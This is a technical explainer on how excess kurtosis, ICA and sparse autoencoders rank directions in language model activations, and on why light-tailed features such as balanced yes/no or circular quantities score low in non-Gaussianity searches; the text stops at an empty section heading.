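# Interpretable features with low or negative excess kurtosis, and why non-Gaussianity searches miss them

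## Directions, projections and excess kurtosis

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information activations carry. They often begin by looking for directions in activation space that represent a property a person can name, such as the token being an apostrophe or the text being a court document. A property represented in this way is called a feature.

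There are infinitely many directions, and most of them mean nothing, so researchers need a way to choose which to examine. One popular criterion favours directions along which the activations are distributed very differently from a Gaussian, usually with heavy tails, where most tokens sit close to the average and a few lie very far out. Excess kurtosis is the standard measure of this. The criterion works well for features that are rarely active, but poorly for a yes/no feature that is on for half of all tokens, a quantity such as position in the text, or a signal present at almost every token.

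### Features as directions

An activation made of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in that space, and the projection of an activation h along it is a single number:

y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

Running the model over a million tokens gives a million values of y for each direction. A search based on kurtosis uses only the histogram of those values, not which tokens produced them.

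Each neuron is one coordinate of the activation, so it is also a direction, but often a poor one for this purpose. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, so if there are more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) illustrates the idea with images, where a person can pick out directions for roughly horse-like, car-like and cat-like pictures that need not line up with any neuron.

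The projection onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not at a right angle to it. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning active on few tokens, because otherwise this interference cancels the gain. So the theory behind the search for overlapping directions is already biased towards rare features.

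### What excess kurtosis measures

Let μ be the mean of the projection y and σ its standard deviation, and let z = (y − μ)/σ be the standardised projection, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Writing E for the average over tokens, skewness and excess kurtosis are

skewness: S = E[z³]

excess kurtosis: κ = E[z⁴] − 3

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail lies on the right. The 3 in the second formula is the value of E[z⁴] for a Gaussian, so a Gaussian has κ = 0. Variables with positive κ are super-Gaussian and those with negative κ are sub-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the Laplace distribution, with its sharp centre and long tails, as a typical super-Gaussian case and the uniform distribution as a typical sub-Gaussian one. (Some theorems in probability use "sub-Gaussian" for a different property, a bound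 on how fast the tails fall off.)

There is a more useful way to write κ. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Applied to z², whose average is 1, this gives

Var(z²) = E[z⁴] − (E[z²])² = E[z⁴] − 1

and so

κ = Var(z²) − 2.

*Severe problems with kurtosis* (Vidmar and Vratanar, 2025) describes kurtosis as reflecting the dispersion of z around +1 and −1. Excess kurtosis κ equals the variance of z² minus 2, so it cannot fall below −2. It equals −2 only if z² never varies, which means z is always +1 or −1. Because z has mean zero, the two values must be equally common, as in a fair coin flip. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2008) describes this distribution as having no tails, since every value lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean.

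Skewed distributions cannot reach the minimum excess kurtosis of −2. Vidmar and Vratanar give the bound, which for excess kurtosis is κ ≥ S² − 2, where S is the skewness. It follows from the identity above (own derivation). The covariance of z and z² is E[z³], which equals S, and the square of a covariance is at most the product of the two variances. Hence S² ≤ Var(z) × Var(z²) = κ + 2. Every two-valued variable meets the bound exactly, so its κ rises as the frequencies of its two values become more unequal.

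Kurtosis describes the tails of a distribution, though many textbooks and websites wrongly call it a measure of how peaked the distribution is. William Gosset, who published as "Student", correctly tied the term to long and short tails in 1927, but he added a drawing of a platypus and two kangaroos as a memory aid. Vidmar and Vratanar suspect that the drawing helped to spread the confusion. In *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, Westfall (2014) concluded that kurtosis carries almost no information about the peak and can only be interpreted unambiguously in terms of how extreme the tails are.

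Excess kurtosis κ depends more on a distribution's tails than on the shape of its peak, as two made-up examples illustrate (own arithmetic). The density 1/(4√|x|) between −1 and 1 rises to infinity at the centre, yet its κ is about −0.2. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has a flat top, but moving one value in a thousand to +10 or −10 with equal chance raises κ to about 51. A negative κ also does not mean that the histogram has two humps; it may have two, one or none.

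Excess kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it depends on the average of z⁴. The value of z⁴ is about 0.06 for a token half a standard deviation from the mean, 1 for a token at one standard deviation, and 10,000 for a token at ten. A few outliers can therefore hide a light-tailed pattern. Suppose a projection is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that κ = −2. If one token in a thousand takes the value +7 or −7 instead, κ rises to about +0.1 (own arithmetic), although 99.9% of the tokens still follow the original pattern.

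Kurtosis is also hard to estimate from small samples. Vidmar and Vratanar drew 100,000 samples of 30, 100 and 1,000 values from each of five distributions. For the lognormal, which has a long right tail, the great majority of estimated pairs of skewness and kurtosis were very far from the true values, even with 1,000 values per sample. Vidmar and Vratanar agree with an earlier judgement that a reliable estimate takes thousands of data points. Studies of activations often have a million. For a million independent draws from a Gaussian, the standard error of κ is only about 0.005 (own arithmetic, from the usual large-sample formula √(24/n)), but the real error is larger because tokens from the same document are not independent. Outliers are the more serious problem, since more data does not remove them.

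### Why a random projection looks Gaussian

Suppose an activation is a sum of many features, each contributing its own direction multiplied by how active it is. A random direction in a high-dimensional space overlaps only slightly with any one of them. In 512 dimensions, the width of the smaller model that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the typical overlap is about 1/√512, or 0.04 (own arithmetic). The activation's projection onto the random direction is then a sum of many small contributions, and by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian if the contributions are roughly independent and none dominates.

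Mixing independent variables pulls excess kurtosis towards zero, whether it starts out positive or negative. Hyvärinen and Oja use the unstandardised version, E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])² for a variable with mean zero, and note that it adds up over independent variables and grows with the fourth power of a scaling factor. The sum of n independent contributions with equal variances and the same excess kurtosis κ therefore has excess kurtosis κ/n. A hundred heavy-tailed contributions with κ = 50 have a sum with excess kurtosis 0.5, and a hundred fair coins, each with κ = −2, have a sum with excess kurtosis −0.02 (own arithmetic).

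A theorem gives the same result for data in general, without assuming a list of features. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Meckes (2008) quantified the approximation in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*. The conditions are, roughly, that the data vectors have similar lengths and that most pairs are nearly orthogonal.

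The condition on lengths matters in practice. If lengths vary a lot between tokens, a typical projection is closer to a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, which has heavy tails. If s is the variance for a given token, the mixture's excess kurtosis is 3 Var(s)/(E[s])², which is never negative (own derivation). The baseline excess kurtosis for a random direction is then above zero, so a mildly sub-Gaussian feature can look Gaussian.

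There is some disagreement about how Gaussian real activations are. In early 2023, Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* presented histograms of the values inside GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and described them as nearly Gaussian with some extreme outliers, which stayed in the same coordinates across tokens and layers. Conjecture attributed the general shape to the central limit theorem. Commenters objected that the tails looked closer to exponential. One of them reported, from unpublished work, that distributions along directions picked out by neurons optimised for sparsity often had two humps or a heavy skew, but expected random directions to be more Gaussian. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) later scaled every activation to the same length and found that random projections were close to Gaussian in three language models.

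If nearly all directions give a Gaussian projection, a direction that doesn't probably lines up with some structure in the data. A non-Gaussian projection can therefore be treated as a sign of a feature. A Gaussian projection doesn't rule one out, because a feature can have a Gaussian distribution of its own. The argument applies to light tails as well as heavy ones, since κ = −1 and κ = +1 are both departures from a Gaussian.

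### Whitening, ICA and sparse autoencoders

Raw activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and many of their coordinates are correlated. Whitening equalizes the variances and removes the correlations. The researcher subtracts the mean, finds the perpendicular axes along which the data are uncorrelated (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix), and divides the data along each axis by their standard deviation there. If the covariance matrix is E D Eᵀ, the whitened data are D^(−1/2) Eᵀ(x − μ), where x is the activation and μ is now the mean activation. Every direction then has variance 1, so variance no longer distinguishes one direction from another. Whitening does not change the kurtosis of any given projection, since each projection of the whitened data is also a projection of the original data, up to a shift and a change of scale.

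Independent component analysis (ICA) models data of this kind as x = As, where the observed vector x is a mixture, through an unknown matrix A, of statistically independent sources s. Hyvärinen and Oja introduce it with two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones, where the task is to recover each voice from the two recordings. Whitening the data leaves only a rotation to find, as Miettinen (2015) notes in *Independent Component Analysis*. Gaussian sources would make this impossible, because independent Gaussians with equal variances have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so ICA allows at most one Gaussian source. Because of the central limit theorem, a mixture of non-Gaussian sources is usually more Gaussian than the sources, so the least Gaussian projections should be the sources.

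Hyvärinen and Oja write that the typical measure of non-Gaussianity is the absolute value or square of kurtosis. Textbook ICA therefore finds light-tailed sources as readily as heavy-tailed ones, and their first illustration of the model uses two uniform sources, which are both sub-Gaussian. The main limitation of ICA for language models is that the basic model has only as many sources as dimensions, so it cannot list all the features of a network in superposition.

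A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network trained to get around that limit. It rebuilds each activation from a dictionary that can hold many more directions than the activation has dimensions. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the dictionary is a matrix M with one direction per row. The SAE first computes a list of latent values, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then forms the reconstruction x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises

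‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant α, and it pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few active latents. This formula is connected to kurtosis, although κ does not appear in it. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the search for a sparse, overcomplete dictionary can be recast as a search for directions that maximise the ℓ⁴-norm, which depends on the sum of fourth powers. For whitened data, that amounts to maximising κ with its sign, so heavy-tailed directions score higher than light-tailed ones.

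### The early evidence for the criterion

Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the shape of a latent's distribution correlates with the latent's interpretability, which they scored automatically. They gave GPT-4 five of the twenty text fragments on which the latent was most active, and it generated a description of what the latent responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on five other high-activity fragments and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

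The authors correlated these scores with the moments of the latents' activity across all layers of the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) and several dictionary sizes. Their text gives correlations of 0.19 for skewness and 0.24 for kurtosis, but their table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Rounding could explain the difference for skewness but not for kurtosis, where the discrepancy changes which of the two is the better predictor. Both kurtosis correlations are weak, corresponding to about 6% (for 0.24) and 2% (for 0.15) of the variation in scores (own arithmetic). The correlations for the mean and variance were weaker still, at −0.09 and 0.02.

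The paper explains the link with the central-limit argument that interference from other active features should be roughly Gaussian, so a real feature will stand out by its heavy tails. The claim about interference is reasonable, but a real feature will stand out this way only if it is itself heavy-tailed. The sample made this likely, since every latent came from an SAE trained to keep activity sparse. The scoring procedure also favors heavy-tailed latents. It builds each description from the fragments with the highest activity, which works well for a latent that responds strongly to a few kinds of text and much less well for one that varies over all text.

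So the 2023 result is a weak correlation among directions that a sparsity penalty had already selected. We can infer little from it about other directions, such as those of features whose projections have light tails.

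## Which features have low or negative excess kurtosis

Excess kurtosis depends only on the values a feature takes and how often it takes each, so we can work out κ for simple features without running a network. The easiest case is an ideal projection that contains only one feature.

### Yes/no features

Suppose a feature is 1 on a share p of tokens, its firing rate, and 0 on all others. The choice of 1 and 0 does not matter, because shifting or rescaling every value leaves κ unchanged. The mean is p, so the feature lies 1 − p above its mean on a share p of tokens and p below it on the rest. This gives

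variance: p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

fourth central moment: p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ = p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)]

Dividing the fourth central moment by the squared variance and subtracting 3 leaves

κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

Alashwali and Kent (2018), in *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection*, reach the same result in different notation while studying methods that look for clusters in data. Some values are (own arithmetic):

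| Firing rate p | Skewness | Excess kurtosis κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 995 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.211 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | −1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 |

A balanced binary feature has the lowest possible κ, while a feature that is on for one token in a thousand has a positive κ about 500 times as far from zero.

The formula also gives the same κ for p and 1 − p. A yes/no feature that is on for 95% of tokens has κ = 15.1, just like one that is on for 5%, because its absence is the rare event. So a signal that is present at almost every token can have a high or low κ, depending on how its strength varies.

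A two-valued feature has zero excess kurtosis κ when p(1 − p) = 1/6, which happens at firing rates p = ½(1 ± 1/√3), or about 0.211 and 0.789. Between these rates κ is negative. A two-valued feature is never Gaussian, and at these two rates its skewness is √2 (about 1.41) in size, while a Gaussian has none. But its standardised fourth moment is the same as a Gaussian's, so a method that relies on κ alone can't distinguish the two.

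### Quantities that vary over a range

A variable that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a has mean square a²/3 and mean fourth power a⁴/5. The ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance is therefore 9/5, so the excess kurtosis is κ = 1.8 − 3 = −1.2.

A quantity that repeats, such as the time of day, fits more naturally on a circle than on a line. Suppose a network represents it as a point on a circle of radius 1, with every angle θ equally common. One coordinate is then cos θ, which has mean 0. The average of cos² θ is 1/2 and the average of cos⁴ θ is 3/8, so the ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance is 3/2 and κ = −1.5. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distribution, so κ is the same in every direction in the plane of the circle.

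A useful quantity whose values follow a Gaussian distribution has κ = 0, and no other moment of its projection would reveal it either.

The balanced binary feature, the circle and the uniform variable belong to one family (own derivation). If a point is equally likely to lie anywhere on the surface of a sphere in k dimensions, each of its coordinates has κ = −6/(k + 2). With k = 1 the sphere is the two points +1 and −1, and κ = −2. With k = 2 it is the circle, and κ = −1.5. With k = 3 each coordinate is uniform, and κ = −1.2. By k = 100, κ is about −0.06. A feature that spreads evenly over many dimensions can therefore look almost Gaussian along every direction, even if its points all lie on a thin shell.

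Quantities with a few evenly spaced levels have excess kurtosis between that of the two-valued and uniform cases. Three equally common levels give −1.5 and ten give about −1.22 (own arithmetic). All these values assume that the levels or angles are equally common, which is rarely guaranteed in real text.

### The effect of noise

A real projection also picks up contributions from other features. Write it as y = f + g, where f comes from the feature and g is everything else, and shift both so that their means are zero. Assume that g is independent of f and also Gaussian, as the central limit theorem suggests. The unstandardised excess kurtosis of y, E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])², is then the sum of the values for f and g. The value for g is zero, and the value for f is the feature's own excess kurtosis κ_f times its squared variance. Dividing by the squared variance of y gives

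κ(y) = κ_f λ²

where λ is the variance share, the fraction of the projection's variance that comes from the feature. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, prove this law for a direction tilted partly into pure Gaussian noise. Noise of this kind weakens the excess kurtosis but cannot change its sign.

Excess kurtosis shrinks quickly as λ falls because it depends on λ². A balanced binary feature that accounts for half the variance of its projection has κ = −0.5, and one that accounts for a tenth has κ = −0.02. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) shows that a non-Gaussian variable plus independent Gaussian noise is never exactly Gaussian, so the full distribution always retains some non-Gaussianity, though it may be far too small to measure.

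For a yes/no feature, the noise turns the two values into two clusters. Let Δ be the distance between their centres, in units of the standard deviation within each cluster. The feature then contributes a variance of p(1 − p)Δ² and the noise contributes 1. With two equally common clusters, separations of 1, 2 and 4 give variance shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and hence κ of −0.08, −0.5 and −1.28. (Alashwali and Kent measure half the separation, so their numbers need doubling before a comparison.)

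Noise also changes the comparison between rare and common features. Here is κ for the same firing rates at a fixed separation (own arithmetic):

| Firing rate p | No noise | Δ = 10 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 995 | 8.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | −1.24 | −1.13 | −0.74 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.85 | −1.28 |

A very rare feature adds little variance to its projection, so noise removes most of its excess kurtosis unless the feature is very strong when it is on. At a separation of 4, the balanced feature's excess kurtosis is further from zero than that of the feature that is on for one token in a thousand. The very large values in the noise-free column therefore describe rare features with a clean, strong signal, and a weak rare feature can look as Gaussian as any other feature.

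Both assumptions behind the law can fail. If the background is independent of the feature but has excess kurtosis κ_g, the total excess kurtosis becomes κ_f λ² + κ_g(1 − λ)² (own derivation). With a balanced binary feature and a mildly heavy-tailed background (κ_g = 1), the total stays positive until the feature accounts for about 41% of the variance.

Noise can also differ between the two clusters, so that it depends on the feature. Grozavescu and Girolami give a general formula for two Gaussian clusters that covers this case. For two equally common clusters with centres 2 apart, κ is −0.5 if both have a standard deviation of 1, but rises to about +0.39 if one has a standard deviation of 2 instead (own arithmetic). A feature that is on half the time can therefore have a positive κ just because the activations vary more when it is on.

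### Negative kurtosis and two peaks

Two separate clusters can give a negative κ even when the histogram has only one peak. For two equally common Gaussian clusters of the same width, separated by Δ, the curvature of the combined density at the midpoint has the sign of Δ²/4 − 1. The density therefore has a single peak at the midpoint until Δ exceeds 2, when a dip appears there. At Δ = 2 the top of the peak is flat, and κ is already −0.5.

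A distribution can also have two peaks and positive κ. With p = 0.1 and Δ = 4, the small cluster forms a clear second peak, but κ is +1.8 because that cluster lies far out in the tail of the whole distribution. A researcher who tests projections for two peaks will therefore find a different set of features from one who looks for negative κ. Only the search for negative κ would find the uniform variable, which has κ = −1.2 and no hump.

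### Features that apply to only some tokens

Many contrasts make sense for only part of a text. Singular versus plural is a property of nouns, for example, and a comma has no number. Suppose such a feature applies to a share q of tokens, where it is +1 or −1 equally often, and is 0 everywhere else. Its mean is zero, and both its mean square and its mean fourth power are q. Therefore

κ = q/q² − 3 = 1/q − 3.

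If the feature applies to every token (q = 1), this is the balanced binary case and κ = −2. κ rises to −1 at q = 0.5, +2 at q = 0.2, and +17 at q = 0.05. The values +1 and −1 are equally common in every case. κ rises only because the feature applies to fewer tokens and the rest have the value zero.

This three-valued variable has zero excess kurtosis at q = 1/3, and *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* uses it to show that κ = 0 does not imply a Gaussian. It is harder to distinguish from a Gaussian than the yes/no feature at p = 0.211, which has nonzero skewness, because its distribution is symmetric and its skewness is therefore also zero. The lowest-order standardised moment that differs from a Gaussian's is the sixth, which is 9 rather than 15 (own arithmetic).

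The same reasoning works for other features with mean zero (own derivation). If a feature has excess kurtosis κ₀ on the tokens where it applies, and it is 0 on the rest, its overall value is

κ = (κ₀ + 3)/q − 3.

A uniform quantity becomes super-Gaussian once it applies to less than 60% of tokens, and a coordinate on a circle does once it applies to less than half. A quantity that is Gaussian where it applies is super-Gaussian overall unless it applies to every token. If a network placed the months of the year evenly on a circle, but only one token in a thousand named a month, a coordinate on that circle would have κ of about 1,500. A search for heavy tails might well find the plane of the circle, even though the circle is sub-Gaussian on the tokens that name a month.

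In a discussion of kurtosis, tails are measured in standard deviations. The three-valued feature never goes beyond +1 or −1, so in one sense it has no tails. Yet κ grows without limit as q shrinks, because the standard deviation is √q. At q = 0.01, a value of +1 lies ten standard deviations from the mean. Excess kurtosis can also be negative even when a density falls off slowly at the extremes. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* constructs a variable that is uniform 99.9% of the time and follows a Laplace distribution otherwise. Its κ is about −1.0, but at a value of 4 its density is about 310,000 times that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

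In theorems where "sub-Gaussian" means a bound on the tails, the classification of these examples is reversed. The three-valued feature is then sub-Gaussian for every q, because its values are bounded, and the uniform–Laplace mixture is not.

### Features whose strength varies

A yes/no feature has a single "on" value, but SAE latents usually respond more strongly to some tokens than to others, and this variation greatly affects κ. A latent that is on for 30% of tokens has κ = −1.24 if its on value is constant. If the on value instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, most responses are weak and a few are strong. The first four moments of that distribution are 1, 2, 6 and 24, so those of the latent are 0.3, 0.6, 1.8 and 7.2. Its variance is 0.51 and its fourth central moment is about 5.34, which gives κ ≈ +17.5 (own arithmetic). No firing rate would make this latent sub-Gaussian,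 and even if it were on for every token, κ would be 6.

A more moderate spread has a smaller but still noticeable effect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a framework that generates artificial activations for testing SAEs, draws the strength of each active feature from a Gaussian and replaces negative results with zero. If the mean strength is 1, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the feature is on for 30% of tokens, κ is about −0.07 (own arithmetic, illustrative numbers), so the 30% variation in strength has removed nearly all of the negative excess kurtosis.

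A latent's firing rate alone therefore does not determine whether its excess kurtosis is positive or negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. At that threshold, a latent that takes the same value whenever it is active has κ = +5.1, and variation in strength can push κ higher. Many latents could count as dense and still be heavy-tailed.

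Training without a sparsity penalty does not guarantee light tails either. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) examines a latent from an autoencoder trained this way, which responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". Of 128,000 sampled activations, 99% were smaller than 0.00002 in magnitude, and the other latents examined had distributions of roughly the same shape. The paper doesn't report kurtosis, but if the remaining 1% of values are so much larger that the others are effectively zero, κ must be roughly 95 or more (own inference). In practice, such a latent is a rare feature whose activation never reaches exactly zero.

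### The corpus and the choice of tokens

A feature's κ depends on the corpus and on how tokens are chosen from it, because p, q and the spread of on values all vary with the text. For example, a singular–plural feature that applies to one token in five has κ = +2 over all tokens and −2 over nouns alone, if singular and plural are equally common. Researchers who study whether a model represents truth often use balanced sets of true and false statements, which brings κ for a truth feature close to the minimum of −2.

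Liu and Han ran their models on a sample of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, cut each document off after 1,024 tokens, and drew a million token positions at random. One of their ICA components responds to the word "after" and has κ = 298. Another responds to the language of computer gaming and has κ = 31, the value for a noise-free yes/no feature that is on for about 2.8% of tokens (own arithmetic). In a corpus where half the text came from gaming forums, a noise-free yes/no feature for gaming language would have κ = −2.

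These two components fit a broader pattern in which components that need more context tend to have lower κ. Liu and Han measured how many of the most recent tokens the model needs to reproduce each component's response, up to a limit of 11, and found rank correlations with κ between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. One component that responds to the repetition of an earlier section header needed almost 8 tokens on average and had κ = 23, which is low compared with "after" but still far above zero. All the components came from a search for non-Gaussian directions, and the measurement used only each component's strongest responses, so the pattern may not hold for features that respond moderately to most tokens.

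Liu and Han calculated these values after scaling every activation to the same length, and the same direction can have a much higher κ in the unscaled data.

The way documents are cut can change whether token position has negative or positive excess kurtosis. If every document fills the whole window and the researcher samples tokens evenly, position is uniform and has κ of about −1.2. If most documents are much shorter than the window and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, early positions are far more common than late ones. Position then also follows an exponential distribution, with κ of about +6 (own derivation).

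## Why maximising kurtosis passes over these features

A search for the highest excess kurtosis ranks light-tailed features low. If the features are independent, it also moves away from a light-tailed feature's direction, even when it starts almost exactly there.

### The fourth-power rule

Suppose each activation is a mixture of independent features, with no more features than dimensions. After whitening, scale every feature so that its values s₁, s₂, … have mean 0 and variance 1. The projection onto any direction is then

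y = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …, where a₁² + a₂² + … = 1

and each squared weight is the variance share of that feature. Multiplying out y⁴ gives many terms, but a term averages to zero if any feature in it appears only to the first power. Only the terms in s₁⁴, s₂⁴ and so on, and those in s₁²s₂² and the other pairs, remain. Because the squared weights add up to 1, subtracting 3 cancels the pairs exactly and leaves

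κ(y) = a₁⁴κ₁ + a₂⁴κ₂ + …

Hyvärinen and Oja use this rule to explain how a search based on kurtosis can find independent sources. The rule also explains why the sign of the kurtosis matters. If a direction along the first feature tilts slightly, so that a small share ε of the variance comes from other features, the first term becomes κ₁(1 − ε)², or about κ₁(1 − 2ε), while the other terms are of order ε². A small tilt therefore moves κ towards zero, whatever the other features are.

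If κ₁ is positive, the tilt lowers κ, so the feature is a local maximum and a maximiser that gets close will converge to it. If κ₁ is negative, the tilt raises κ, so the feature is a local minimum. For a balanced binary feature, mixing in 5% Gaussian noise raises κ from −2 to about −1.8, so a maximiser keeps moving away from the feature.

Some current methods maximise signed κ. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) rotate a neuron's weight vector to raise log(1 + kurtosis), with a penalty for moving too far from the original vector. They calculate kurtosis from weights rather than activations, using the neuron's effect on each entry in the model's vocabulary. High kurtosis means that the neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens.

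The method works well for such concepts. Its directions predicted what activates a neuron more often than SAE directions did, scoring 0.46 to 0.71 against 0.33 to 0.49. But Avrahamy and colleagues treat low kurtosis as a sign that a neuron mixes several concepts. A neuron that raised half the vocabulary and lowered the other half by the same amount would have the lowest possible kurtosis, even if the split followed one simple rule.

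### Blends of balanced features

Suppose a search has found every heavy-tailed feature, only balanced binary features remain, and each new direction must be at right angles to the earlier ones. The rule then gives κ(y) = −2(a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + …), which is highest when all the weights are equal. An equal blend of n features has κ = −2/n (own derivation), so a blend of two has −1 and a blend of four has −0.5. The maximiser therefore returns an equal blend of all the remaining features.

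With two features, each coded as +1 or −1, the blend is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. It is high when both features are on, low when both are off, and zero when they differ. The only direction at right angles to it is (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Both directions have κ = −1, and neither isolates a single feature. Someone who read only the tokens with the highest values might conclude that the model represents the combination of the two properties. With a hundred balanced features, the blend has κ = −0.02, and a researcher might conclude that nothing was left to find.

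### Maximising the absolute value

The obvious fix is to ignore the sign and maximise |κ|, which makes a balanced binary feature a local maximum with a score of 2. Kurtosis has long been used this way. In *Fourth Moments and ICA*, Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues mention its use in searching for clusters and in general tests for non-Gaussianity.

A light-tailed feature can score at most 2, while heavy-tailed features have no upper limit. A noise-free yes/no feature that is on for 1% of tokens has κ of about 95. If it supplies a share λ of a projection's variance and the rest is independent Gaussian noise, the projection has κ = 95λ², which reaches 2 when λ is only 14.5% (own arithmetic). In whitened data, that projection's direction is about 68 degrees from the rare feature's own direction, yet it scores as high as a perfectly isolated balanced feature. For a feature that is on for 0.1%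 of tokens, a share of 4.5% is enough.

If a researcher ranks candidate directions by |κ|, many directions that only weakly pick up a rare feature can rank above the balanced ones. A search that returns only local maxima avoids this problem, because it would continue from each of those directions to the rare feature. But it may never reach the balanced feature, whose κ is negative. In the search Hyvärinen and Oja describe, each step moves in the direction that raises κ fastest if κ is positive, or lowers it fastest if κ is negative. If the steps are small, a search that starts with positive κ never crosses zero.

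If the data contain rare features, most starting points are likely to have positive κ, because κ averaged over all directions has the same sign as the mean κ of the features. One 1% feature outweighs 47 balanced ones in that mean (own derivation, from the fourth-power rule). Using the absolute value of κ makes it possible, but not likely, to find balanced features.

### The log-cosh measure

Because outliers affect kurtosis strongly, ICA programs often replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly. A common choice is G(u) = log cosh u, where cosh u is the average of e^u and e^(−u). G(u) is close to u²/2 near zero and close to |u| − 0.69 far from zero, so a token ten standard deviations from the mean contributes about 9.3 rather than 10,000.

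Hyvärinen and Oja measure the non-Gaussianity of a standardised projection y by

(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

where ν is a standard Gaussian. The square removes the sign, so a departure in either direction counts. The values for some noise-free cases are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Projection | κ | Mean log-cosh | Difference from Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for 0.1% of tokens | 995 | 0.031 | −0.343 |
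| On for 1% | 95 | 0.098 | −0.277 |
| On for 10% | 5.1 | 0.280 | −0.095 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.401 | +0.027 |
| Balanced binary | −2 | 0.434 | +0.059 |

The balanced binary feature has the highest mean log-cosh possible for a variable with variance 1. Very sparse variables have a mean log-cosh close to zero, so they can differ from the Gaussian by at most about 0.375. The range is still lopsided, but much less than for kurtosis. The 1% feature is 47 times as far from the Gaussian as the balanced feature by κ, but less than 5 times as far by log-cosh.

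Using log-cosh instead of kurtosis also stops many projections with only a small rare-feature component from outranking a balanced feature. A projection that gets 14.5% of its variance from the 1% feature and the rest from Gaussian noise ties with the balanced feature on |κ|, but its log-cosh difference is only about 0.017, less than a third of the balanced feature's (own arithmetic). Any clean rare feature still outranks a balanced one.

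Liu and Han use log-cosh in their ICA of language models, but they write the objective as maximising the sum of G over all tokens and components, without subtracting the Gaussian value or squaring the difference. With G as log-cosh, this objective would favour light tails, since the balanced binary feature has the highest mean. Yet the components they report are overwhelmingly heavy-tailed. The printed formula is best read as shorthand, because they ran FastICA, which does not simply maximise that sum.

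### Where FastICA stops

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja developed, looks for a unit vector w in whitened data x. It starts from a random w and repeats two steps. It computes

w⁺ = E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w

where g is the derivative of G, and then rescales w⁺ to length 1. It stops when the old and new vectors lie on the same line, even if they point in opposite ways. For log-cosh, g is the hyperbolic tangent.

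In the kurtosis version of the procedure, where g(u) = u³, one step changes the weight aᵢ of feature i into κᵢaᵢ³ before rescaling, if the features are independent (own derivation). A negative κᵢ flips the sign of the weight at every step, but this doesn't matter because w and −w define the same direction. The procedure converges on the feature with the largest initial value of √|κᵢ| × |aᵢ|, so it can settle on a light-tailed feature. But for it to converge on a balanced feature over a 1% feature, the balanced feature's initial weight must be about 6.9 times as large.

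Hyvärinen and Oja also state that FastICA can estimate both sub-Gaussian and super-Gaussian components, so the sign of the excess kurtosis is no obstacle. They derive FastICA as an approximate way to find the optima of E[G(wᵀx)], which can be maxima or minima. The original paper, *A Fast Fixed-Point Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis* (1997), makes the same claim in its abstract for all non-Gaussian components, whatever their distributions. Maximum-likelihood versions of ICA, however, require knowing whether each source is sub-Gaussian or super-Gaussian, and Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a wrong assumption gives completely wrong results.

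A single run still favours heavy tails, but FastICA usually estimates many components. It prevents them from all converging on the same source by keeping their directions at right angles in the whitened space. It either finds the components one at a time or adjusts them all together after each step. If there are exactly as many independent features as dimensions, a complete set of components has to include the light-tailed features, because there are no others to fill the remaining directions. A full ICA basis can therefore contain sub-Gaussian components, even though a search for the single most non-Gaussian direction would almost never return one.

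### Four ways to miss a feature

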